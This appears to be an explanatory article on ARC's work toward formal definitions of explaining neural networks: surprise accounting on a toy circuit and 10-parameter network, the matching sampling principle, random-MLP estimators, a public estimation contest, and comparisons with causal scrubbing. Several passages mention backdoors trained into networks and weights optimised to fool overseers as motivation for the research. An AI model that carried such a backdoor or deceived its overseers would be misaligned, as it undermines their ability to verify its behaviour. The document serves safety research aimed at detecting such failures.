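ARC therefore looked for features, and identified what five of the neurons approximately compute. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative). At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. Neuron 7 takes the amount by which the old sum exceeds the new number, and neuron 6 does the same with the old value of neuron 2 alone. On the sequence 6, 9, 4, they give these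 values:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Largest so far (2 + 4) | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 7 gives the gap between the largest number and the latest one, which is 5. Neuron 6 gives the same gap with the 9 left out, which is only 2. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number just before the 9. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC built a network by hand that computes all 10 of these "leave-one-out" maxima with 22 hidden neurons, and it was 99% accurate.

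Many interpretability papers would present this kind of result as an explanation, but it gives no estimate that explains why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not untangled. The hand-built network has more neurons than the trained one, and nobody has matched most of the trained neurons to the hand-built network's parts. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with more significant errors for the more complex neurons. ARC expects a successful estimate would have to combine features like these with symmetries and region-by-region checks, mostly by algorithm.

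Two readers of *AlgZoo* worked on the problem in the comments. One fitted a formula to the activations of four neurons, including three of ARC's five. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and its coefficients depend on how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though closer to 95% on some subsets. That left 10 neurons unexamined, and the reader didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

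The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and that its angle indicates a position in the sequence. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes the position of the largest number from that of the second-largest. He also found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. The errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers, so an explanation of the 95.3% has to cover them too.

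ARC asked whether Keane could turn his account into a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights, because a correlation that has only been observed is itself a coincidence to explain. Keane responded by working out which neurons are active at each step. For given positions of the two largest numbers, this makes the network's calculation linear, and two or three dimensions carry most of the information about the answer. He wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for. ARC has since published work on random networks and started a contest to improve its estimates for them, but has not announced a solution for the 432-parameter network.

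### How many bits of optimisation?

One of the two numbers the definition compares, the bits of optimisation, is hard to determine for a trained network. In principle, we could generate random networks and measure what fraction perform as well, but at 40 bits we would need about a trillion networks to find one, and at thousands of bits this is impossible. The size of the weights sets an upper limit that is easy to calculate, but we can use it only to show that an explanation has failed. For the 10-parameter network, the limit is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight, so an explanation several times worse than ARC's would still fall below it.

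Even for the Boolean circuit, 23 bits is not the minimum. Using De Morgan's laws, we can move every NOT back to the inputs, swapping ANDs and ORs along the way. This is an exact rewriting, like the rescaling of the 10-parameter network, so it adds no surprise. The rewritten circuit always outputs TRUE if three conditions hold:

- the final gate is an OR (1 bit);
- each of the eight inputs reaches the two halves with opposite signs (8 bits);
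- no pair of matching gates consists of two ANDs (2.9 bits, because each of the seven pairs has a 3/4 chance of meeting this condition).

The halves needn't be exact opposites, because once all the NOTs are at the inputs, changing an AND to an OR can only turn a FALSE output into TRUE. The total is about 12 bits, so at least one in 4,000 random circuits has the property that ARC's author used 23 bits of selection to produce. ARC had allowed for this, saying that no further structure remained unless the construction was accidentally redundant.

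The definition accepts both explanations because neither exceeds 23 bits, although one needs only half as much coincidence as the other. Training may similarly apply more optimisation than a network's accuracy requires, which would make full understanding too easy to claim. Counting only the bits of optimisation needed would fix this, but it would require knowing how common networks that accurate are.

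The total for the 10-parameter network is also too high. In a reply to readers, ARC said that an explanation shouldn't add bits for a check whose result it has already explained. Counting 4 bits for comparing *p* and *q* in the four outer wedges breaks this rule. For example, when *x* is positive and *y* is much larger, only the first neuron is active, and Δ is a negative multiple of y − αx, where −α is one of the entries of A. The coefficient of *y* is larger because α is less than 1, which the 14 bits already cover. The same is true in the other three wedges, so the total should be about 36 bits. The correction slightly strengthens ARC's case, but it also shows that bits are easy to miscount even in a network with 10 weights.

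ARC would rather build the explanation while the network trains, so that the accounting can cover how the network was optimised, including any backdoor trained into it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives another reason. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights this way, nobody could recover it after training.

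### Who decides what is a coincidence

Noticing the final OR gate added one bit because ARC considered only two kinds of gate. A reader objected that the explanation should also have to specify which gate it was, which takes almost 4 bits for one gate out of 15. ARC called its choice "somewhat arbitrary" and explained that the calculation assumes a reference class, a population of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and each wire has a 50% chance of having a NOT. A different class gives different totals. If exclusive-or gates had been as likely as AND and OR gates, a matching pair would contain one AND and one OR with probability 2/9, and the same 23-bit explanation would take about 32 bits.

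In this case the change does no harm, because the bits of selection also rise to 32 when we count them against the larger class. The comparison is safe as long as we count both numbers against the same class. But ARC also wants to allow explanations that combine several classes, or that use "subjective" ones with no exact definition, and then nothing ensures that the two counts match. ARC described the core problem as unresolved.

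The difficulty arises because a heuristic estimate depends on what the observer already knows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the probability that a coin landed heads, which can reasonably differ between two people who know different things about how the coin was made. Similarly, someone who already knew that the bottom half of the circuit was a negated copy of the top would not be surprised at all by the circuit's constant output.

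The total also depends on how precisely we specify what needs explaining. To explain why the 10-parameter network is right at least 99% of the time, *p* and *q* need to agree only to about 1 part in 16. By ARC's count, that lowers the total from 40 bits to 26. A language model does countless things we might want to explain, and no explanation could cover them all equally well. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, the plan is to weight each thing by its importance and allocate a limited amount of computation accordingly, rather than decide which things need explaining. He considers this problem, called capacity allocation, crucial for explaining anything interesting, and says that nobody knows how to solve it.

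### Explanations that nobody can read

The definition does not require that a person be able to understand the explanation. ARC imagines starting with a generic explanation that has many adjustable numbers and using gradient descent to minimise its total surprise. The result might consist of millions of numbers and still count as full understanding. ARC acknowledges this by describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

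ARC can defend accepting explanations that no person has read because it wants to use explanations to estimate and verify properties of networks. A program can do that, just as a computer can check a proof too long for any mathematician. But this departs from what most people mean by understanding, and it makes mistakes in the count harder to catch. We could see that 4 of the 40 bits were redundant only because each step was simple enough to follow. With a machine-made explanation, people would have to trust that the program had counted every coincidence once and against a sensible reference class.

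A very short explanation can also be useless. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. The researcher at ARC points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine the entire network. But we would have to repeat the training to learn anything from this description. He suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these ideas half-baked because ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

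## Matching sampling: accuracy for a given amount of compute

Surprise accounting requires knowing how many bits of optimisation went into a network, which nobody can measure for a large network. ARC has since adopted a standard that researchers can check by experiment. Researchers can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs, and the error shrinks predictably with more runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an estimate deduced from the network's structure should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

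### The principle

If a network's outputs have variance Var, the average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N. For outputs that are 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005. ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance that the user sets. The matching sampling principle has these parts:

- The network M_θ has an architecture M and weights θ, and turns a string of bits *x* into a number.
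- The advice π describes the network's structure and is at most about as long as θ.
- The estimator G is a program that takes the weights, the advice and the tolerance, and returns an estimate of the average output. Each architecture has one estimator, which must work for all weights.
- The error budget is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random samples.
- The time budget is proportional to the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.

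In ARC's first version, suitable advice exists for any weights, and with it the estimator stays within the time budget and satisfies

( G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)] )² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)]

at every tolerance. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its answer. Random sampling meets both budgets on average without any advice, so the principle would be trivial without this last condition.

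ARC uses a circuit with 100 input bits to explain why it expects the principle to hold. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, a difference that could be detected with some 10,000 samples. If the gap is too large to be chance, it must have a cause. Perhaps several gates share inputs, and the advice can identify the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49%, but if the advice includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

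If there is time to run only 512 of the 1,024 inputs, the estimator counts those outputs exactly and assumes that half of the rest are 1. If the outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is 1/8192, compared with 1/2048 for 512 random samples. Because the gain is sometimes this modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. It expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

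### Advice that contains the answer

This version has a loophole. The advice can simply state the network's average output, and the estimator can copy it.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a context *c*, which is random and which the advice can't depend on. The estimator must now work out the average output for whatever context comes up:

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ]

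A context of 100 bits allows 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list in advice no longer than the network, so the advice has to contain something that helps with most of them.

ARC can't demand accuracy on every context, because a network might treat *c* as a program and run it, and the estimator would have to predict the output of any program without relevant advice. Averaging the error over contexts avoids this demand but allows rare failures. Suppose the outputs are 0 or 1 equally often in every context, and the budget is 1,000 samples. The permitted mean squared error is 0.00025, and an estimator that is wrong by 0.5 on one context in a thousand, and exact on the others, stays within it.

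### Building the advice during training

The repaired principle says that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". Let T be the training algorithm, which turns a random seed *s* into weights, and let A be an explaining algorithm that receives the same seed:

θ = T(s),  π = A(s),  Time(A) ≤ O(Time(T))

The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts. With the seed, A can follow training step by step and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the weights. If this takes as much compute as training, it doubles the total, which ARC considers a small increase.

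The estimator doesn't have to be able to verify the advice. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. No structure explains the high average, but A has a record of the search and can include what happened in the advice. ARC allows the estimator to use such advice without checking it, because the error requirement already covers whatever advice A produces. If the advice had to be verifiable, the estimator would need more time by a factor of about the size of θ, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

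### What "mechanistic" means

Suppose the advice supports an estimate of 0 for the average output and contains no other information about the network. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20. It counts the 100 outputs and leaves its estimate for the other inputs at 0, because nothing in the advice connects them to the ones it checked.

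A hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence about the next output, so this looks perverse as a prediction. ARC answers that the evidence shows only that the pattern has a reason, not what the reason is. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until the advice contains that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its quick test is whether a method avoids random sampling, though it admits this test isn't entirely correct. Michael Winer of ARC uses a broader rule that a method must never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons as well as whole networks, so finding a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't establish that it holds in general. An estimator may still use randomness to choose what to examine.

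Winer gives the example of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate can be based on the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the scores are unrelated. The unchecked numbers then contribute nothing to the estimate, which is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common, so the mechanistic estimate is far better in this case, but it could be terrible if the presumption were false. Winer holds that any such failure has a reason, which someone could supply as advice.

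### Random products

ARC started with problems that involve no training, where there is no learned structure for advice to describe. One is to find the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of each of *k* random boundaries through the origin. In a plane, each boundary is a line, and we can describe it by an arrow that points to its correct side. If two arrows are at right angles, the probability is 1/4, as the presumption of independence would suggest. If they are 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3. In general, the answer is the average of a product

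h₁(x) · h₂(x) · … · h_k(x)

in which each factor is 1 on the correct side of its boundary and 0 on the other.

ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step, it replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial to keep the calculation manageable. At the end, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. Similar methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true. Others estimate the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries. For boundaries and logical formulas, ARC's methods match sampling or do better, up to logarithmic factors. For some kinds of permanent, they still do worse than sampling.

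### Random networks

The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every node takes input from all the nodes in the previous layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, gave MLPs random weights and estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Each estimate is for a particular network with known weights, but the errors are averaged over many networks.

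They used cumulant propagation, which carries means, covariances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. These are known exactly for normally distributed inputs, and passing them through a layer's weights is also exact. They approximated the activation function, max(0, z), with a series of polynomials and dropped the smaller terms. This is safe for two different neurons because their covariance is typically about 1/√n in a network of width *n*. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so they separately calculated the terms that involve the same neuron more than once. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

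For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

The experiments used networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations, the paper's best methods were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order correlations. These comparisons don't measure running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on operations that make up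 only a small part of the count.

The advantage was clearest for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability *p*. With N samples, the typical error of sampling is about √(p/N). When *p* is below 1/N, this error exceeds *p*, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Using as much compute as N = 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

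They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, without running either on samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as training moves the weights away from random values.

That limitation is central to whether the principle is a criterion of explanation, because random weights contain no learned structure. The algorithm therefore needs no advice, and the experiments don't test whether advice can capture what a network has learned. In 2025, ARC was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even there, because the correlations that matter most may be of high order. ARC's partial solution supplies tables of coefficients as advice, but ARC still had to find an efficient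 way to add up the resulting terms. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether the principle holds when the number of layers grows without limit, or when ever greater precision is required for a narrow network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the networks in Phase 1 were 256 wide and 32 deep, much deeper than those in the paper. An entry's score is its error multiplied by a factor for the computation it used, so lower scores are better.

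Phase 1 closed in August. The fullest account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which jamesrahenry (2026), a participant, compiled with help from a language model. The best documented entries ran the networks on inputs spread very evenly over a sphere, as in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). Methods that relied on deduction did worse than plain sampling.

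| Entry | Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Random sampling | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread inputs, corrected by a partial deduction | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi | Deduction with some fitted constants, no sampling | 16.5 |

Team Puffi used deduction for the early layers, which reduced the error of its sampling method by about 18%. Its purely deductive entry had 77% less error in the last layer than third-order cumulant propagation on a set of 30 networks, but was still much less accurate than the sampling methods.

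These are scores on the public networks, and the organisers hadn't announced results on the held-out ones when the census appeared. The organisers had removed two entries with scores far lower than any published technique could explain. An earlier version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a participant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Someone may therefore have a better deductive method that they haven't published.

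The outcome is evidence that the existing algorithms don't extend easily to deeper networks. It doesn't refute the principle, since the proof covers only networks that are very wide for their depth, and the paper had already reported trouble at eight layers. The outcome is also relevant to a bolder conjecture by Wu and colleagues, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given a record of how the parameters were chosen. If that is true, deduction should eventually beat estimates from evenly spread inputs as well as from random ones.

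It is also unclear whether the undefined term covers the approach behind the best published entries. Its evenly spread inputs are the same for every network and needn't be random, so it could pass ARC's quick test. It fails Winer's rule, because it assumes that the network behaves elsewhere as it does at the chosen points. Yet the points are arranged to give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five, which is a deductive argument for using them if the network is close to such a polynomial. The score alone evidently doesn't capture what ARC is looking for. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards prizes for the best method at its discretion and is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

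Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which should suit cumulant propagation better. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

### Facts that the weights can't justify

Unlike random networks, trained networks have learned about the world. In 2025, Matolcsi objected that some of what they do has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, and nobody can deduce that history by analyzing GPT-2. An explanation has to accept it as a brute fact, which he calls an empirical regularity. But if researchers may accept anything the data supports, they could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and the explanation would not help them find out whether that will continue. Matolcsi thinks ARC's project is most likely to fail on this point.

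One reply is that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent somehow determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from general rules, so a search for explanations that runs alongside training could make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that the search is harder, because it must explain dangerous behaviour even where doing so doesn't improve the model's performance. A researcher at ARC conceded that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem, but expected it to become more concrete once a theory of explanation exists.

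In 2026, Winer gave a more specific answer on behalf of ARC's approach, arguing that we should treat the network and the world differently. Training has optimised the network's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, so we should deduce what the network does. Nobody has optimised nature that way, so we can learn about the world from samples, unless someone has tampered with the training data.

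For example, suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the network computes x². We could run it on T samples and average the outputs. Or we could use the samples only to estimate the mean *m*, then deduce that the average output is m² + 1. If the true mean is 1, the squared error is about 6/T for the first method and 4/T for the second.

This seems to deal with the "Barack Obama" case. We can check real text to see that the name is common, so we only need to deduce from the weights that GPT-2 produces it. The claim that a model behaves well is about the model, so samples wouldn't be enough. The example works because we already know that its inputs are normally distributed, but nobody has a comparable formula for the text that people send to a chatbot. A second network could generate realistic text, but it would have to learn from real data, and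 Matolcsi points out that explaining that network raises the same problem. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this, though he now sees it as a series of bounded technical questions.

### Whether an efficient estimate explains anything

An estimate may be accurate and take little compute without helping anyone understand how the network works. The estimator for random MLPs computes an average by processing huge tables of correlations, and a person who read the tables would learn little. Conversely, turning a correct account of a mechanism into an estimate may take too much compute to compete with sampling.

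As with surprise accounting, ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not a person can read them. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes the matching sampling principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value.

The random context gives this view some support, because advice that helps with a vast number of questions nobody chose in advance must contain more than a few memorised answers. A single figure for recovered loss can't show that. But efficiency doesn't establish that a method is deductive, as the challenge demonstrated. ARC hasn't defined the condition that separates explanation from good statistics, so for now the principle works better as a research target than as a test that others could apply to a proposed explanation.

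### Plans as of mid-2026

Winer describes a plan in which ARC would detect structure as training adds it and convert that structure into advice. ARC would then estimate a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. ARC is extending its estimators to other architectures and hopes to hand some of this work to academics. Recurrent networks are particularly important because they reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation.

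For trained networks, the leading idea is compression. If ARC could describe a network's weights as a typical draw from a more specialised random process, a method that works on average for that process might work for the network too. The results on random networks would then be a starting point for trained ones.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

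## One circuit judged by each criterion

ARC built its always-TRUE circuit to illustrate surprise accounting, but the circuit is small enough to judge by the other criteria too. Let A(x) be the value of the top half on the input *x*. The bottom half computes the opposite value with its own gates, so the final gate outputs

A(x) OR NOT A(x)

For illustration, we assume that A is true on half of all inputs. The share can't be exactly half, because a tree of AND and OR gates that uses each of eight inputs once is always true on an odd number of the 256 combinations. If the share is *p*, each failure rate given below as a quarter becomes p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter.

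### Swapping the top half

Suppose we have two high-level models of the circuit. In the parallel model, both halves read the input, as they do in the circuit. In the chain model, only the top half reads the input, and the bottom half negates the top half's value. Both models output TRUE on every input, so we need interventions to tell them apart. We can run the circuit on a base input *x* and overwrite the top half's value with the one it takes on a source input *x′*.

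| A(x) | A(x′) | Circuit after the swap | Parallel model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| true | false | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE |
| false | true | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| false | false | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |

The parallel model agrees with the circuit on every swap of the top half, the bottom half or both. The chain model is wrong in the second row, which covers a quarter of the swaps, because changing its top half also changes its bottom half, while the circuit's bottom half still depends on the base input. The chain model's interchange intervention accuracy for the top half is therefore 75%. Since it predicts TRUE after every such swap, its accuracy is just how often the circuit outputs TRUE.

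Swapping only the bottom half would not reveal the mistake. The circuit and both models then output A(x) OR NOT A(x′), so the chain model scores 100%.

A third model has no inner variables and outputs TRUE for every input. It is also a causal abstraction of the circuit, because replacing the whole input never changes the output. Geiger and colleagues say mechanistic interpretability aims to find intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. The constant model and the parallel model both fit that description, and causal abstraction provides no basis for choosing between them.

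### Resampling both halves

Suppose a causal scrubbing hypothesis claims only that the final gate is an OR and that the value of each half makes no difference. We can then take the top half from one random input and the bottom half from another. Each is FALSE half the time, so the output is FALSE a quarter of the time.

A heuristic argument gives the same figure without running anything. If we presume that the halves are independent, the probability of TRUE is

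1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

which was ARC's estimate after noticing the final OR gate.

The two figures agree because scrubbing is an experimental way of presuming independence. Redwood Research proved that, among all the ways of choosing inputs that give each step of the hypothesis its usual combinations of values, scrubbing uses the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Scrubbing therefore removes any dependence that isn't part of the hypothesis. One of the researchers later described the score as how good the model would be if it relied on no correlations in the input except those named in the explanation.

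In an ordinary run, both halves of the circuit receive the same eight random bits, so the inputs have 8 bits of entropy. Giving each half a separate input raises this to 16 bits. Under the hypothesis that the top half represents A and the bottom half represents NOT A, A must have the same truth value in both inputs, which reduces the entropy to 15 bits. The output is then always TRUE. The hypothesis therefore identifies the only bit that the halves must share for the circuit to work.

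Redwood Research has considered limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, to encourage more specific explanations. On this circuit, the correct hypothesis would reduce it by 1 bit, and a hypothesis that permits no swaps would reduce it by 8. Without such a limit, causal scrubbing does not penalize explanations that leave too much untouched.

### Where scrubbing and heuristic arguments differ

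Redwood Research acknowledges ARC's strong influence, but the two methods differ in several ways.

If several inputs to a node have no counterpart in the hypothesis, the standard scrubbing algorithm takes all their values from the same random input rather than sampling each one independently. Both halves of the circuit feed the final gate, so if neither has a counterpart, they keep their opposite values and the output stays TRUE. A researcher gets the figure of 3/4 only by specifying that the halves may come from different inputs. Redwood Research decided against sampling everything separately by default, partly because the result would then depend on how the researcher divided the network into nodes.

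Scrubbing also has no counterpart to ARC's next step, in which the pattern of NOTs raised the estimate from 0.75 to 0.78. That estimate averages over every possible arrangement of the AND and OR gates, whereas scrubbing always runs the circuit's actual gates.

A more serious difference is that a scrubbing hypothesis can introduce a correlation that the model doesn't have. In an example from Redwood Research, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled version of the number), which it can't compute. In easy mode, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, the scores are 10 and −20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average across both modes is 0.25. Now suppose someone falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model guessed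 the required bit, and the average rises to about 2.6. In a heuristic argument, someone would have to derive the link between the output and the right answer from the model's structure.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which tests the method on artificial graphs with known answers, finds that false hypotheses pass mainly when improvements on some inputs cancel losses on others. This cancellation can't happen in the always-TRUE circuit, because every output is already right and scrubbing can't improve any of them.

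One limit listed in the same post is that the method can't distinguish hypotheses with the same outputs. According to a reply to the post, this isn't generally true. If a hypothesis breaks quicksort into several steps but the model sorts with merge sort, scrubbing those steps should damage the model's performance.

The chain model gives some support to both sides. Redwood's rules allow a connection in the hypothesis only where the network has one, and no wire runs from the circuit's top half to its bottom half, so the chain model isn't a permissible hypothesis. But the rules also let a researcher replace the network's graph with any other that gives the same outputs. If we rewrote the bottom half as a NOT gate attached to the top half, the chain model would pass perfectly. Redwood acknowledges that some rewrites are unenlightening, and says that scrubbing is meant to check an interpretation,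 not to ensure that it is mechanistic.

### What to assume about an unexplained half

If we have noticed only the final OR gate, a proof gives a very different answer. It must allow for the worst case, in which both halves always output FALSE, so it guarantees only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 0% of the time. The guarantee rises to 100% once we compare the halves and find that every gate and wire in one has its opposite or match in the other. This takes 22 comparisons instead of 256 runs. ARC points out that the best explanation needn't be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, treating its output as random might be the best anyone could do.

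The matching sampling principle permits no error here, because the output never varies and a single random run gives the exact average. Estimates of 0.75 and 0.78 therefore both fail. However, an estimator given the pattern of gates as advice can check the 22 pairs in roughly the time of one run and return exactly 1.

Loss recovered may be undefined here. The right answer is always TRUE, so shuffling the right answers, Redwood's usual baseline, changes nothing. The baseline loss and the circuit's loss are both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. If we instead set both halves to FALSE for the baseline, the baseline loss is 1 and the constant TRUE recovers all of it.

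### Describing the outputs or explaining the circuit

A list of the circuit's outputs takes 256 bits, while "always TRUE" takes only a few. "Always TRUE" is therefore the best explanation if the criterion is how briefly it describes the input-output data. But it would be equally good for every other circuit that always outputs TRUE, including one with no gates.

ARC notes that total surprise resembles a standard statistical score for choosing between models, and a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. The post's author replied that the two share a basic idea but address different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a dataset. Here the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the method would select a circuit that ignores its input. Built from AND, OR and NOT gates, that circuit might be x₁ OR NOT x₁,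 where x₁ is the first input. Surprise accounting instead grades explanations of why the given circuit behaves as it does.

By that standard, "always TRUE" restates what needs explaining. It doesn't mention any gates, so all 256 outputs are as surprising as before. The simpler circuit x₁ OR NOT x₁ doesn't help either, because no part of the top half has to equal x₁.

We could apply description length to the circuit instead of its outputs. Given the tree structure, each of the 15 gates can be AND or OR, and each of the 30 wires may or may not carry a NOT, so describing the circuit takes 45 bits. The pattern in ARC's explanation fixes 23 of these choices, so a description that uses it needs only the other 22 bits, plus a short statement of the pattern.

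The same 23 bits therefore reduce the description length but add to the total in surprise accounting. A regularity shortens the circuit's description precisely because a random circuit would be unlikely to have it. In surprise accounting, the added surprise is worth accepting because it removes 256 bits of surprise about the outputs. A regularity in the gates that had no effect on the output would still shorten the description, but it would only add to the total surprise.

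Gauderis and colleagues propose a version of description length that falls between these two. It treats the network's behaviour as the data but also requires an explanation to be faithful to each part, so "always TRUE" fails as an explanation of the two halves because nobody could recover A from it.

### Three more explanations

The criteria also disagree about other kinds of explanation, such as a complete copy of the always-TRUE circuit or a lookup table for a network that has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions with no pattern among them.

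The third involves redundancy. Suppose the bottom half of the circuit now copies the top half instead of negating it. The output becomes A(x) OR A(x), which equals A(x), so either half is enough to produce it. Now suppose an explanation mentions only the top half.

| Criterion | Copy of the circuit | Lookup table of memorised answers | One of two redundant halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Pass: every circuit is an abstraction of itself | Pass as a model with only inputs and outputs, wherever the answers are stored | Fail: a quarter of swaps of the top half give the wrong output |
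| Causal scrubbing | Pass: permitted swaps preserve the value of every gate | Pass: the rules allow rewriting any function as a table | 50% of loss recovered: a random bottom half spoils a quarter of the outputs |
| Loss recovered, with everything unexplained set to FALSE | Pass: nothing is left to remove | Pass: the table gives every answer | Pass: removing the bottom half changes nothing |
| Description length | Fail: as long as the circuit | Pass: no rule gives the answers in fewer bits | Pass for the outputs; fail for the circuit, because half the gates are missing |
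| Proof | Exact, but only by running all 256 inputs | Exact, and no shorter proof is likely | Guarantees only 50% accuracy |
| Surprise accounting | Fail: 256 bits remain | Pass, if no other explanation has a lower total | Fail: about 128 bits remain |

The copy gets 256 bits because ARC's count takes the circuit as given, so a second copy adds no information. Arguably the total should be at most 45 bits, since the copy's 45 yes-or-no choices determine every output. The conclusion would be the same, because 45 is still almost twice the 23 bits of the best explanation ARC gives.

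The figures in the last column come from how each criterion treats the half of the circuit that the explanation doesn't mention. When A is true, the top half alone makes the output TRUE, but when A is false, the output is right only if the bottom half is FALSE. A proof has to assume the bottom half is TRUE in those cases, so it guarantees only 50% accuracy. If we presume independence, the bottom half is FALSE half the time, so each of the roughly 128 inputs on which A is false adds one bit of surprise. Pointing out that the bottom half copies the top adds 22 bits to the explanation and removes all of that surprise.

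Setting the bottom half to FALSE makes it look unnecessary, and the same test would make the top half look unnecessary too. Redwood Research gives a similar example of a model that normally uses one module but has learned to fall back on another when the first is switched off. Zeroing the first module makes it seem useless, while resampling, which feeds it values from random inputs, shows that the model depends on it. Resampling is therefore the better test for redundant mechanisms.

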